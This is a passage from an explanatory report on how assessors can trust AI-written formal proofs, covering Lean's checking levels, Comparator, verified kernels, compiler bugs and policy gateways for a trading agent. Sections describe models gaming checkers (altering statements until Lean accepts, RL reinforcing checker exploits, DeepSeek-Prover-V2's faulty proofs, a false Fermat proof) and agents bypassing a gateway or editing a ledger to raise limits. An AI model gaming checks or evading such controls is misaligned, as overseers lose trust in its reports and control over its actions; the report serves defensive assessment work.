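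The release repeats AWS's 99% claim but includes no error rate for PitCrew's own policies and no information about who reviewed them. According to the release, PitCrew also verifies decisions with mathematical proof "rather than a confidence score". But Amazon's service uses a confidence score, based on how many of its models translated the answer the same way, and the proof begins only after that translation. The reported time savings may be real, but they are not evidence that the checks are accurate.

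### Pressure to produce something that passes

When a model keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, it can either fix the error or change what the code states. Zhang and colleagues measured this by switching their system's tools on and off. Lean's error messages accounted for most of the increase in statements that compiled, but nearly half of that increase was in statements that failed the faithfulness test. The messages also increased the number of faithful statements.

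Their system only had to write statements, not proofs. When a model also writes the proof, a simple precaution is to finalize the statement first, as in the pilot study of privacy lemmas described earlier, so that any later change is easy to detect.

A model can also make a conclusion easier to prove by adding assumptions. Wang and colleagues asked models to state the background assumptions behind a contract. For a clause that only required a party to return materials on request, one translation added several permissions and obligations with no basis in the clause. The instructions asked for assumptions, so this does not show that the model was trying to make the proof easier, but the additions would affect the proof in the same way whether or not it was.

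All five models in that study were also sometimes wrong when asked what answer Z3 would give. Their error rates ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. An assessor should therefore rerun the solver rather than rely on the model's account of the result.

Repeated attempts can get a bad answer past a weak checker even if nobody intends to deceive it. An and colleagues let a model revise rejected answers up to ten times, using the checker's feedback. For 14 of the questions, the source document contained no answer, so the checker should have rejected every attempt. With a single language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, as the checker, the model eventually got an answer approved for all 14. With three models voting, it succeeded for nine. With Automated Reasoning checks, a formal method, it succeeded for only one, although this method also approved far fewer answers overall. An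 assessor should ask how many attempts came before the version that passed.

### How well the remedies work

Amrollahi and colleagues tested back-translation. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English without seeing the original, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver compares the two formal versions. Before any repair, they matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law.

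A match is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the model translates the 10% rule as order ≤ 10 × capital. An accurate translation back into English is "no order may exceed ten times the firm's capital", and translating that sentence accurately gives order ≤ 10 × capital again. The two formal versions match, but both are wrong. A compliance officer who read the English sentence would notice the mistake immediately.

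The test can still help people decide which rules to review first, perhaps because rules that are hard to translate once are hard to translate again. People reviewed 25 translations and found a wrong detail in 1 of the 14 whose formal versions matched and in 3 of the 11 whose versions did not. The other 8 mismatches were false alarms. Across the whole study, a separate language model compared the original English with the back-translated English. It found signs of changed meaning in about 16% of the rules that matched and 29% of those that did not, but this measure is unreliable on legal text.

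If people are going to read the English version, it has to be accurate. Amazon's service generates it from fixed templates instead of using a language model. Vatsa and colleagues use a language model to simplify a description derived formally from an access-control policy, then measure how closely the simplified version matches what the policy allows. If the match is too poor, their tool shows the formal description instead. In a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest task from 39% to 93%.

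Another remedy is to require agreement among several translations. By default, Amazon's service approves an answer only if three translations by language models agree. Compared with using a single translation, this reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169. Because all three translations of the answer use the same policy rules, agreement among them cannot reveal a mistake in those rules.

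Showing that two translations agree can also be hard. Zhang and colleagues took 183 pairs of accepted translations, each pair from a single textbook statement, and tried to prove in Lean that the two translations in each pair were equivalent. They succeeded for 113 pairs. The other 70 may also be equivalent, since the search for a proof was limited.

Model judges are convenient and, in mathematics, fairly accurate. Zhang and colleagues used two, GPT-5.2 and Gemini, to check translations by Aristotle. In a random sample of 59 translations, the judges agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 54. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the judges' 46 acceptances but only 10 of their 13 rejections. Using two judges added little protection, because Gemini accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

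In Amazon's own test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, given time to reason and asked to judge the answers directly, approved 622 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones. Its approvals were right 92.7% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the formal method, Automated Reasoning checks. The formal method wrongly approved about a fifth as many answers, but mostly because it approved far fewer answers overall.

A fixed vocabulary, like the table of financial terms and Lean symbols that Rashie proposes, stops a model from using different symbols for the same thing. Amrollahi and colleagues gave their models nearly 200 predefined terms but did not measure how the models performed without them. They found that when the vocabulary lacked a term that a rule needed, the model used the closest one available, and sometimes chose different substitutes in the first and last translations. Missing terms were one of four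 recurring problems among the 26 rules that none of the repair methods could fix, along with nested conditions, exceptions, and limits that depend on another quantity.

Amazon's service can instead report that it cannot translate an answer into the policy's vocabulary. That is safer than substituting an approximate term, because it shows a person which term is missing. Someone still has to check the definitions of the existing terms.

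## Checking a proof whose author is not trusted

Suppose the compliance officer has approved the formal version of the 10% rule, and the trading agent submits an order with a proof. The agent may be careless, or its training may have rewarded anything that passed a check. An assessor can ignore both possibilities if no author, however clever or hostile, can get the checker to accept a false statement.

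### Completeness and soundness

Computer scientists study this situation under the name "interactive proof". A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier, which is a fast program, that an answer is correct. The verifier can ask questions over several rounds and choose them at random. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, give the two guarantees that a verifier must offer:

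- Completeness: for every input, an honest prover can always convince the verifier of the correct answer.
- Soundness: for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can convince the verifier with a probability above s, a small number called the soundness error.

Soundness protects the recipient, but a verifier that rejected everything would be sound and useless, so completeness is also needed to protect honest authors from rejection. Soundness holds even if the prover has read the verifier's code, so the recipient doesn't need to keep the code secret. It also holds for every answer, including one that an attacker has chosen, unlike the average that An and colleagues reported as soundness.

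If s is above zero, repeated attempts increase the author's chance of getting a false claim accepted. With s at 1%, the chance is at most 1% for one attempt, but up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, for at least one success in 100 independent attempts. The recipient can lower the limit for a single attempt from 1% to 0.01% by requiring the author to pass two independent runs.

### Self-Proving models

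A model's average accuracy is little help in judging whether a particular answer is correct. Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum therefore propose training models to prove each answer to a fixed verifier. They presented the work at the machine learning conference NeurIPS under a different title.

A model is β-Self-Proving if, on an input drawn from a specified distribution, it has a probability of at least β of producing an answer and convincing the verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with a probability of at most s, the soundness error, so the model must be right with a probability of at least β − s. If a model convinces the verifier on 90% of inputs and the soundness error is 1%, the model is right on at least 89% of them.

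The value of β depends on the model and its inputs, but soundness does not. On unfamiliar inputs, a model may fail to prove many of its answers, which wastes its owner's time, but its wrong answers are no more likely to pass.

Amit and colleagues analyse two training methods. In Transcript Learning, the model learns to imitate records of exchanges in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model produces its own exchanges, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. The second method needs no records, but the model can't learn unless the verifier accepts some of its exchanges. They prove that Transcript Learning converges under assumptions that include convexity, which large neural networks generally lack. The recipient's guarantee doesn't depend on that result, because soundness holds however the training went.

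A small experiment in the paper concerns arithmetic, and the greatest common divisor shows how such a proof works. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the model answers 53 and supplies the numbers 1 and −1. The checker confirms two facts:

1. 53 divides both numbers, because 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.
2. 212 × 1 + 159 × (−1) = 53.

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides the left-hand side of the equation, so it must divide 53 and can't be larger than 53. The checker doesn't need to search for divisors or have information about how the model found its answer.

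| Claimed answer | Does it divide both numbers? | Can the equation hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Yes | Yes, with 1 and −1 | Accepted |
| 106 | No, it does not divide 159 | Yes, with 2 and −2 | Rejected |
| 1 | Yes | No, the left-hand side is always a multiple of 53 | Rejected |
| −53 | Yes | Yes, with −1 and 1 | Accepted, unless the checker requires a positive answer |

A checker that tested only the equation would accept 106, and one that tested only division would accept 1. The last row shows that a programmer can easily make a checker unsound by forgetting one condition. With that condition included, s is zero because the check uses no randomness.

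Amit and colleagues assume that the correct answer has been defined, and that people write the verifier, prove that its soundness error is small and run it somewhere trustworthy. Interactive proofs exist for a wide range of problems, including every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. If a compliance rule uses a phrase such as "reasonably designed", the difficulty is more likely to be defining compliance than finding a way to verify it.

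### Lean's four levels of checking

Lean's kernel uses no randomness, so its soundness error is zero if its design and code are correct. But much can go wrong before a proof reaches the kernel. Lean's tactics are programs, and building someone else's proof runs that person's code. The Lean Language Reference describes four increasingly strict checks.

| Check | What it involves | What it catches | What can still get through |
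|---|---|---|---|
| Editor mark | Looking for a blue double check mark beside the theorem | Gaps in that theorem's own proof, and honest bugs in tactics | Gaps in earlier theorems, and invented axioms |
| Axiom list | Running `#print axioms` | Gaps and invented axioms anywhere the theorem depends on | Code that adds theorems without a kernel check |
| lean4checker | Sending the stored proofs through the kernel again | Theorems that bypassed the kernel, and errors in how Lean keeps track of what it has checked | Corrupted proof files, altered notation, and attacks on the computer |
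| Comparator | Building the proof in a sandbox and comparing it with a trusted statement | Deliberately misleading proofs, and bugs that affect only some of the kernels in use | Failures of the assumptions listed below |

Authors write `sorry` where a proof is missing, and Lean turns it into an axiom called `sorryAx`, so the gap shows up in the axiom list. But the editor marks a theorem as finished even if an earlier theorem that it uses contains a `sorry`.

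How strictly to check a proof depends on its author. The manual calls a proof attempt honest if its author is trying to create a valid proof, even if the code has bugs. It calls code malicious if it is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. An assessor can use this category as a precaution without deciding whether a model has any intent. The manual reserves the strictest check for high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards and "unaligned AI". A compliance proof from the system under assessment belongs with these cases, because the system is allowed to act if the proof passes.

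The editor mark is not enough, because it can appear on an invalid proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor marking a few lines as a proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The security company had found a faulty function for splitting text, which gave one result under its logical definition and another when Lean ran the compiled version. Together, the two results produced a contradiction, which could have been used to prove any statement, including that the $5.1 million order complies.

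The false proof used native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and adds the result as an axiom instead of having the kernel work it out, so the kernel was not at fault. This was visible in the axiom list, which showed a fourth axiom beside the three standard ones. The fault affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days of the report.

Authors also use native evaluation for legitimate reasons, mainly speed. According to the manual, it is generally trustworthy inside well-tested tactics, but external checkers cannot verify the result because they have no access to Lean's compiler. An assessor who wants an independent check should ask for a proof without native evaluation. The two-line proof about the $4.9 million order already qualifies because it uses plain `decide`, which does not use native evaluation.

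### Comparator, step by step

Comparator is a program that tests whether a submitted file proves a statement that someone else wrote. The assessor prepares a "challenge" file with the statement and leaves the proof blank:

```
abbrev Complies (order capital : Nat) : Prop := 10 * order ≤ capital
theorem order_ok : Complies 4900000 50000000 := sorry
```

The author returns a "solution" file with the same theorem and a real proof. The assessor also lists the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. According to the documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the program then works as follows:

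1. It builds the challenge file inside a sandbox.
2. It exports the result as plain data, which contains definitions and proofs but no code that runs.
3. It builds and exports the solution file in the same way.
4. It checks that every definition used in the challenge's theorem is identical in the solution.
5. It checks that the solution's proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It sends the solution through Lean's kernel and, if the assessor has chosen this option, through nanoda, a separately written kernel.

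Steps 4, 5 and 6 each block a different trick. If the solution defined `Complies` as `True`, or changed the meaning of `≤` beforehand, the definitions would differ and step 4 would fail. If the solution added an axiom stating that every order complies, step 5 would reject it. If a tactic added the theorem without proving it, the kernel would reject the theorem in step 6.

The guarantee also depends on how the assessor prepares the challenge. The documentation warns against leaving definitions for the author to fill in. Suppose the challenge asks for a proof that the $4.9 million order is below a limit but leaves the limit blank. The author could set the limit at $1 trillion, and Comparator would accept the proof.

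Several assumptions remain even when the assessor follows the instructions:

- The challenge file, the files it imports and the project's settings are trustworthy, and the statement means what the assessor thinks it means.
- Nobody has already built the author's file on the same computer. Its code could have altered the challenge file.
- The sandbox works, which also requires a sound operating system and hardware. The recommended command guards against a known weakness that Linux 7.1 will fix.
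- The assessor does not run Comparator from an account with administrator privileges.
- Comparator's own code is correct.
- The kernels in use do not all have a bug that lets the same false proof through.
- Lean's logic is itself sound.

The assessor must check the first assumption by reading, as described earlier. An assessor who doubts the sandbox can have someone build the solution on another computer and pass on the built files, so that none of the author's code has to run during the check. Checking the proof with more kernels makes it less likely that they all share a bug. Slides from Lean (2026) list the official kernel in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself. Anyone can submit another kernel to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site.

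### The DeepSeek prover in 2025

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for exploiting flaws in its checker. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a discussion on a forum for Lean users, pointed out that the usual training method rewards a model for each theorem the checker accepts. If the model finds a flaw in the checker, training will reinforce the use of that flaw. The people running the training would get no warning, because their records would show only another success.

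The discussion followed a real case in which published solutions from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model, exploited a fault in Lean. One proof contained an unfinished step, but Lean's front end, the part that reads the source code, did not flag it. The theorem was true, but the model had not proved it. The missing step was meant to be a well-known inequality about averages, but the model's Lean version was false because it used whole-number division where the inequality needs fractions. Jason Rute, whose warnings about notation came up earlier, thought that DeepSeek's researchers had relied too heavily on the front end. Running the kernel again would not necessarily have helped, because the kernel finds no errors in a theorem that disappears before reaching it.

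Nobody in the discussion knew whether the model had looked for a loophole. Rute suggested it might have treated the faulty step as legitimate reasoning. In either case, the recipient gets a proof with a faulty step.

Rute proposed extending the usual check by listing the axioms and comparing the theorem before and after the model has worked on it. Comparator now does both. Lean's developers built it to support AIMO, a series of competitions for mathematical AI, where entrants also have an incentive to get past the checker.

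GasStationManager suggested a further safeguard for training: including some statements known to be false. If the model "proves" one of them, the checker must be faulty. GasStationManager also cautioned that if developers discard every model caught this way, the models that remain may be those that exploit flaws but avoid the traps. Rute added that a model may not attempt an obviously false statement. An assessor can apply the same idea more easily, by submitting deliberately bad proofs to the whole checking process before relying on it. A proof that the $5.1 million order complies would be a suitable test.

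Another proposal was to have a language model read the proofs without access to Lean. GasStationManager tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both released in 2025. Both models identified the unfinished step in the DeepSeek proof, but they also rejected a different DeepSeek proof that had passed the checkers. Another participant found that, in the unfinished proof, o3 had reported some errors that did not exist and Opus 4 had missed some real ones. Newer models may do better, but a language model reviewer can only suggest where to look.

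### The Riemann Hypothesis in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had written with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. The released proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read.

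Other people had good reason to be cautious. Anthropic stood to gain from the announcement because its shares had started trading the day before (ENTER.CO, *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*). Alpöge acknowledged that the argument used methods he did not fully understand. Even so, on 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof as correct.

They used a test that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published on 12 November, before the proof appeared. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists the test's four questions for any result described as "checked in Lean". The answers below come from the communities' joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints.

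| Question | Answer in the joint statement |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | It is Mathlib's own definition, `RiemannHypothesis`, which experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same export file. |
| Does it prove that statement? | The community wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche, another checker, both confirmed that the proved theorem matches it. |
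| Could the proof exploit a flaw in Lean? | The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers in other programming languages examined the exported proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs of their own soundness. |

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal version of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib, more than a year before the proof. The formal statement therefore did not come from Alpöge or Claude. According to Xataka, the definition fits on one line.

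Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his own checks. Press reports from 22 November give these results:

- All 175,187 modules, the separate files that make up the proof, compiled without errors.
- The five main theorems, which also cover a generalization of the hypothesis, use only Lean's three standard axioms.
- A rebuild on an isolated computer with no network connection reproduced the export file exactly, all 61.5 billion bytes of it.
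- According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three.
- lean4lean accepted every module. Five had first stopped at a limit on the number of calculation steps, and passed when Sutherland raised it.

Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements mathematically equivalent to the hypothesis. This resembles asking for short consequences of a long specification, because a definition with a hidden mistake would probably fail to produce the expected results.

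thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as writing that he and Claude formalized the argument "without assumptions". Other people could use the axiom list to check most of that claim without relying on his word, and reading the theorem's premises settled the rest. IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately compiled the modules and checked the axioms, and that nanoda accepted 1,484,729 declarations.

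The accounts disagree about whether the official kernel had finished checking the exported proof. The joint statement lists the kernel among the programs that had checked it, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Sutherland's run of the kernel on the full export was still in progress on 22 November. ENTER.CO reports the same and adds that the kernel had by then accepted each module separately. Someone else may have completed the full run earlier. Other checkers had accepted the whole export, so the discrepancy gives little reason to doubt the theorem, but an assessor should ask for the log of each check as well as the summary.

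Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug, but a mistake in the definition or a flaw in Lean's logic could also make it wrong. The experts' review makes a mistake in the definition unlikely, and the soundness proofs for con-leche and con-ron address the possibility of a flaw in Lean's logic.

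A trading firm could use the same tools, because they work the same way for any theorem. But Buzzard's question about the statement would be harder for the firm to answer. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann Hypothesis means, and the people who formalized it had no stake in this proof. A firm's policy is usually private, its formal version is new, and a model may have written that version. Certifying 17 million lines in a day therefore doesn't show how long an assessor would need for a thousand lines of policy.

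### Verified checkers

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that using one program to check another can seem circular, but replies that Lean's kernel exists in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. That is a good defence against programming mistakes, and Xataka notes that Lean's kernel has sometimes been wrong. But every version implements the same logic, so if that logic allowed a contradiction, even a correct version would accept a proof of a false statement. Whether different kernels share other errors is part of the wider question of independence.

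A verified checker is one that comes with a proof of its own correctness. A complete proof has to establish two things:

1. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic.
2. Those rules cannot lead to a false conclusion.

The first is a claim about a program, like the claim that the trading firm's gate never accepts an order above the limit, and it can be proved in Lean itself. But a theorem published by the logician Kurt Gödel in 1931 limits where a proof of the second can come from.

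According to the joint statement, con-leche and con-ron cannot accept a false proof "relative to set theory". Set theory is the usual foundation of mathematics, and the phrase means the guarantee holds if its axioms do. This replaces trust in Lean's logic with trust in axioms that mathematicians have studied for about a century.

### Gödel's limit on self-certification

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to theories that include basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, such as Lean's logic and set theory. If such a theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

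The argument uses a sentence, G, that refers to its own provability. Call the theory T.

1. Gödel showed how to write, in the language of arithmetic, a sentence G that is equivalent to "T does not prove G".
2. Suppose T proved G. Checking a given proof is a calculation, so T could also prove "T proves G". But that contradicts G, which T has just proved. A consistent T therefore does not prove G.
3. T can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself. It can prove "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G", which is equivalent to "if T is consistent, then G".
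4. If T could also prove that it is consistent, it could combine the two results and prove G. Step 2 shows that a consistent T cannot do this.

An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent. If a theory covered by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem proves its own consistency, it must be inconsistent.

The limit applies even to the 10% rule. Suppose a firm wanted its checker's logic, T, to prove this guarantee about its own certificates:

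for every order and every capital: if T proves that the order complies, then the order complies

T can show by calculation that an order of $5.1 million does not comply when capital is $50 million. If T also proved the guarantee that its certificates are always right, it could prove that it never proves the $5.1 million order complies. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that this order complies, so T would have proved its own consistency. No consistent T can do that, so a consistent T cannot prove the guarantee, even for a rule that needs only multiplication and comparison.

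This does not weaken any individual certificate. T can still prove that the $4.9 million order complies, or that the gate's code enforces the limit for every order. People can also prove T consistent in a theory with stronger assumptions, but that theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so someone eventually has to accept some axioms without proof. An assessor is far more likely to encounter a badly translated policy or a bug in a checker than an inconsistency in Lean's logic.

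The limit matters when the system being assessed produces a proof that its own checking can be trusted. Such a proof may be useful because writing it can expose accidental programming mistakes. The assessor should ask what the proof assumes and which program checked it. If the only program that checked the proof is the one it describes, a fault that makes the program accept false statements could also have made it accept this proof.

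## Connecting the proof to the system that runs

Suppose the trading firm has a gate written in Lean, with a correct proof that it never accepts an order above 10% of the capital figure it receives. Programmers then rewrite the gate in a faster language, compile it, and connect it to a database of balances and to an exchange. The theorem covers none of that work. The assessor still has to find out whether the running program behaves like the Lean version, whether the capital figures it receives are correct, and whether the agent can trade without going through the gate.

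### From source code to compiled program

A proof about the source code applies to the running program only if the compiler preserves the code's meaning, and ordinary compilers sometimes don't. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of tests with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. When one output differed from the majority, they suspected the compiler that had produced it.

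"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes more than 325 bugs reported to 11 development teams. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, mistranslated the kind of comparison that makes up most of a gate. The compiled code evaluated "1 is greater than 255" as true.

The 11 included CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith exposed six bugs that made CompCert generate wrong code, all in the unproved front end, which prepares the source code for the proved stages. It also exposed an error in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. The description omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the proof was valid for a slightly different processor. CompCert therefore produced instructions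 that the real processor could not represent, although the next tool in the chain rejected them.

The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which optimize the code, but they found bugs in those stages of every other compiler they tested. They also tested a later development version of CompCert for about six years of processor time without finding any wrong code. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) reviewed the bugs known by then and again found none in the proved parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the processor's instructions.

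The nuclear industry uses CompCert for safety software. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe how the company Framatome builds programs that can shut down a reactor:

1. Engineers draw a diagram of connected function blocks.
2. A code generator translates the diagram into C.
3. A separate verifier checks that the C code has the same blocks and connections as the diagram, and that each block runs after the blocks that feed it.
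4. CompCert compiles the code, but only if the verifier has accepted it.

Even with this toolchain, Berard and Kreckel write, the complete control system still needs comprehensive validation.

Other projects rely on an ordinary compiler. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents CopilotVerifier, which verifies C code for monitoring other software but assumes that the compiler, Clang, works correctly. The paper warns that a different compiler, version or setting could change what the program does, and leaves users to guard against this. An assessor should therefore ask for the compiler's version and settings. The assessor should also ask for a digital fingerprint of the compiled program and compare it with the copy on every server, because copies can differ, as they did at Knight Capital, where one of eight servers was running different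 code from the rest.

### From the proved model to the production code

A rewritten gate can differ from the proved one even if the formula looks the same. Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, but a 32-bit number in an ordinary program cannot exceed 4,294,967,295. In many programs, a larger result wraps around to zero and continues from there. For an order of $429,496,730, ten times the amount is 4,294,967,300, which wraps around to 4. The program accepts the order because 4 is less than $50 million, even though the theorem about the Lean gate is still true.

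Cedar, Amazon's access-control language, has the same division between a proved Lean model and separate production code in Rust. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains why Cedar's developers accepted this. They could have run the Lean version, but few programmers know Lean, and tracing a failure might have meant reading C code that Lean had generated. They could have tried to prove the Rust code correct, but they judged that the tools available then could not handle enough of Rust.

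They chose instead to test the two versions against each other on randomly generated policies, data and access requests. These and related tests found 21 bugs. Some mismatches came from errors in the Lean model, which, for example, rejected a valid way of writing internet addresses. A mismatch therefore doesn't always mean the production code is wrong.

The tests can catch a bug only if one of their inputs triggers it. In a typical run of one generator, 35.5% of the policy conditions were just "true" or "false", which exercised little of the code. A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%. The tests still missed some bugs, including an error in how the Rust code handled `in`, the operation that determines whether a user belongs to a group. Cedar's parser, which reads the text of a policy, has no Lean model, so only tests cover it. AWS says it releases a new version of Cedar only when the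 model, proofs and differential tests are up to date.

For the trading gate, the tests should include orders at the limit, zero capital and the largest numbers the program can store. Tests with orders of up to $20 million would never reveal the wraparound.

### Bugs around the proved parts

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each of these distributed systems runs on several computers that exchange messages and keep copies of the same data. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and testing it with faulty networks and disks.

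| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that a duplicated message would take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could report an incorrect program as verified if the operating system sent them a signal at the wrong time |
| Code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A client of Verdi could hide extra commands inside a request |

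The researchers spent more than eight months on the study, looked specifically for errors in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, and found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such errors, so the proofs had prevented a serious class of bug. Three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers did not look for bugs in operating systems or hardware. Still, their results agree with the CompCert tests, and together they suggest that an assessor should concentrate any testing on the kinds of components that were faulty. These were typically only a few hundred lines long, and a toolkit the researchers built to test them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

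### AI provers and production Rust

By 2026, proving properties of production Rust had become more practical. The tool Aeneas translates Rust into Lean, so the theorem is about a translation of the code engineers maintain rather than a separate model. The translation includes the limits on integer size, so someone trying to prove the 32-bit gate correct would discover the wraparound.

In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) applied this method to SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. AI agents wrote most of the proofs, and Lean's kernel checked them. The project covers 16,700 lines of Rust, some of it experimental, and needed 237,000 lines of Lean. It uncovered minor flaws in code that Microsoft had already deployed. Early in the project, verifying one component took about six months. By September 2026,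 an agent could formalize, write and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, plus a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues don't treat this comparison as a measure of productivity, because their tools changed along the way.

To make the specifications easier to review, Ho and colleagues keep them as close as possible to the published standards, line by line, and run them on official test cases. They also list what the proofs take for granted:

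- The Rust compiler works correctly, and so do Aeneas and its companion tool Charon.
- The team's descriptions of special processor instructions, transcribed from manufacturers' manuals, are accurate.
- Programs that call the library respect each function's conditions.

The theorems say nothing about whether an attacker could learn a secret key by timing the program.

In some projects, the proof covers a rewritten version of the production code. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) verified code from Plonky3 and RISC Zero, two sets of tools for cryptographic proofs. When Aeneas could not translate a Plonky3 function, they wrote a simpler one and verified that instead. They call the two functions equivalent but report no proof of it.

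In their main example, they describe one theorem as showing that a function's result never exceeds a certain distance. The Lean statement covers only calls without an optional input. The result also appears to stay within the distance when that input is present, but this theorem does not prove it.

An AI prover completed two of the six theorems planned for that function, and the paper says the other four remained unproved in the public code. *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, a web page from Klaus and colleagues' company, Runtime Verification, lists six theorems for the function, with no gaps in their proofs. The only translation tool the page names is Aeneas, and the unfinished proofs use a different one, so both statements may be true. The assessor should ask which files the claim refers to and check those.

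*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan et al., 2026) gives a better idea of how often AI provers succeed. Its system, which uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model, solved 669 of the 672 competition mathematics problems in PutnamBench. With 30 minutes for each statement, it also proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements about Rust programs translated into Lean. Some of these statements were false by design, so the system could not have proved them all. The programs were an AI agent's solutions to programming exercises, and may be easier or harder to verify than a firm's own code.

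### From the input data to the facts

Suppose the gate, its compiler and its proof are all correct, but the firm's capital feed shows $80 million when the firm actually has $50 million. The agent submits an order for $7.9 million. The gate calculates that 79,000,000 ≤ 80,000,000 and accepts the order. The proof is valid, but the real limit is $5 million, so the order breaks the rule by $2.9 million.

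The author of the proof can make this assumption visible by including the firm's actual capital in the theorem:

if feed ≤ actual capital and 10 × order ≤ feed, then 10 × order ≤ actual capital

Lean can check this statement but not whether its first condition is true. The firm has to support that condition with other evidence, such as a comparison with its bank's records. If the comparison shows that the feed never overstates capital by more than $1 million, the gate can subtract $1 million before applying the limit. If the feed shows $50 million, the largest permitted order would then be $4.9 million. The margin would not protect the firm from a $30 million error.

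A digital signature on the feed shows which system sent the figure and that nobody has altered it since, but a system can sign a wrong or outdated figure. The gate should also check the figure's age and ignore repeated messages. Chapar, one of the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, accepted duplicate messages, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. A capital feed with that bug could replace today's $50 million with last week's $80 million.

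The assessor should also find out who can change the underlying records. If the trading agent can edit the account ledger, it can raise its own limit without changing the gate or the proof.

### Other ways the system could act

A gate controls only the orders that pass through it. Amazon sells a service that places a gateway between an AI agent and its tools, and checks each request against Cedar policies before the tool runs. PolicyLayer's *AWS just made the case for deterministic policy at the MCP gateway* quotes AWS as calling this "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent". PolicyLayer sells a similar product, so it has an interest in the claim.

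A proof about a gateway doesn't rule out ways around it, which depend on what else the agent can reach. An agent that can run commands on a computer and read a file containing the exchange password could send an order directly. It could also ask an employee or another agent to place the order, or buy a financial contract that the gateway doesn't count as an order.

The firm can reduce the risk by giving the exchange credentials only to the gateway and blocking the agent's other network connections. The gateway should send the order itself, because if it only returned an approval, the agent could change the order before sending it. The assessor can then compare the exchange's list of trades with the gateway's log. Any trade with no matching log entry must have bypassed the gateway. This comparison detects a bypass only after the trade, so the assessor should also have someone try to bypass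 the gateway before the firm relies on it.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

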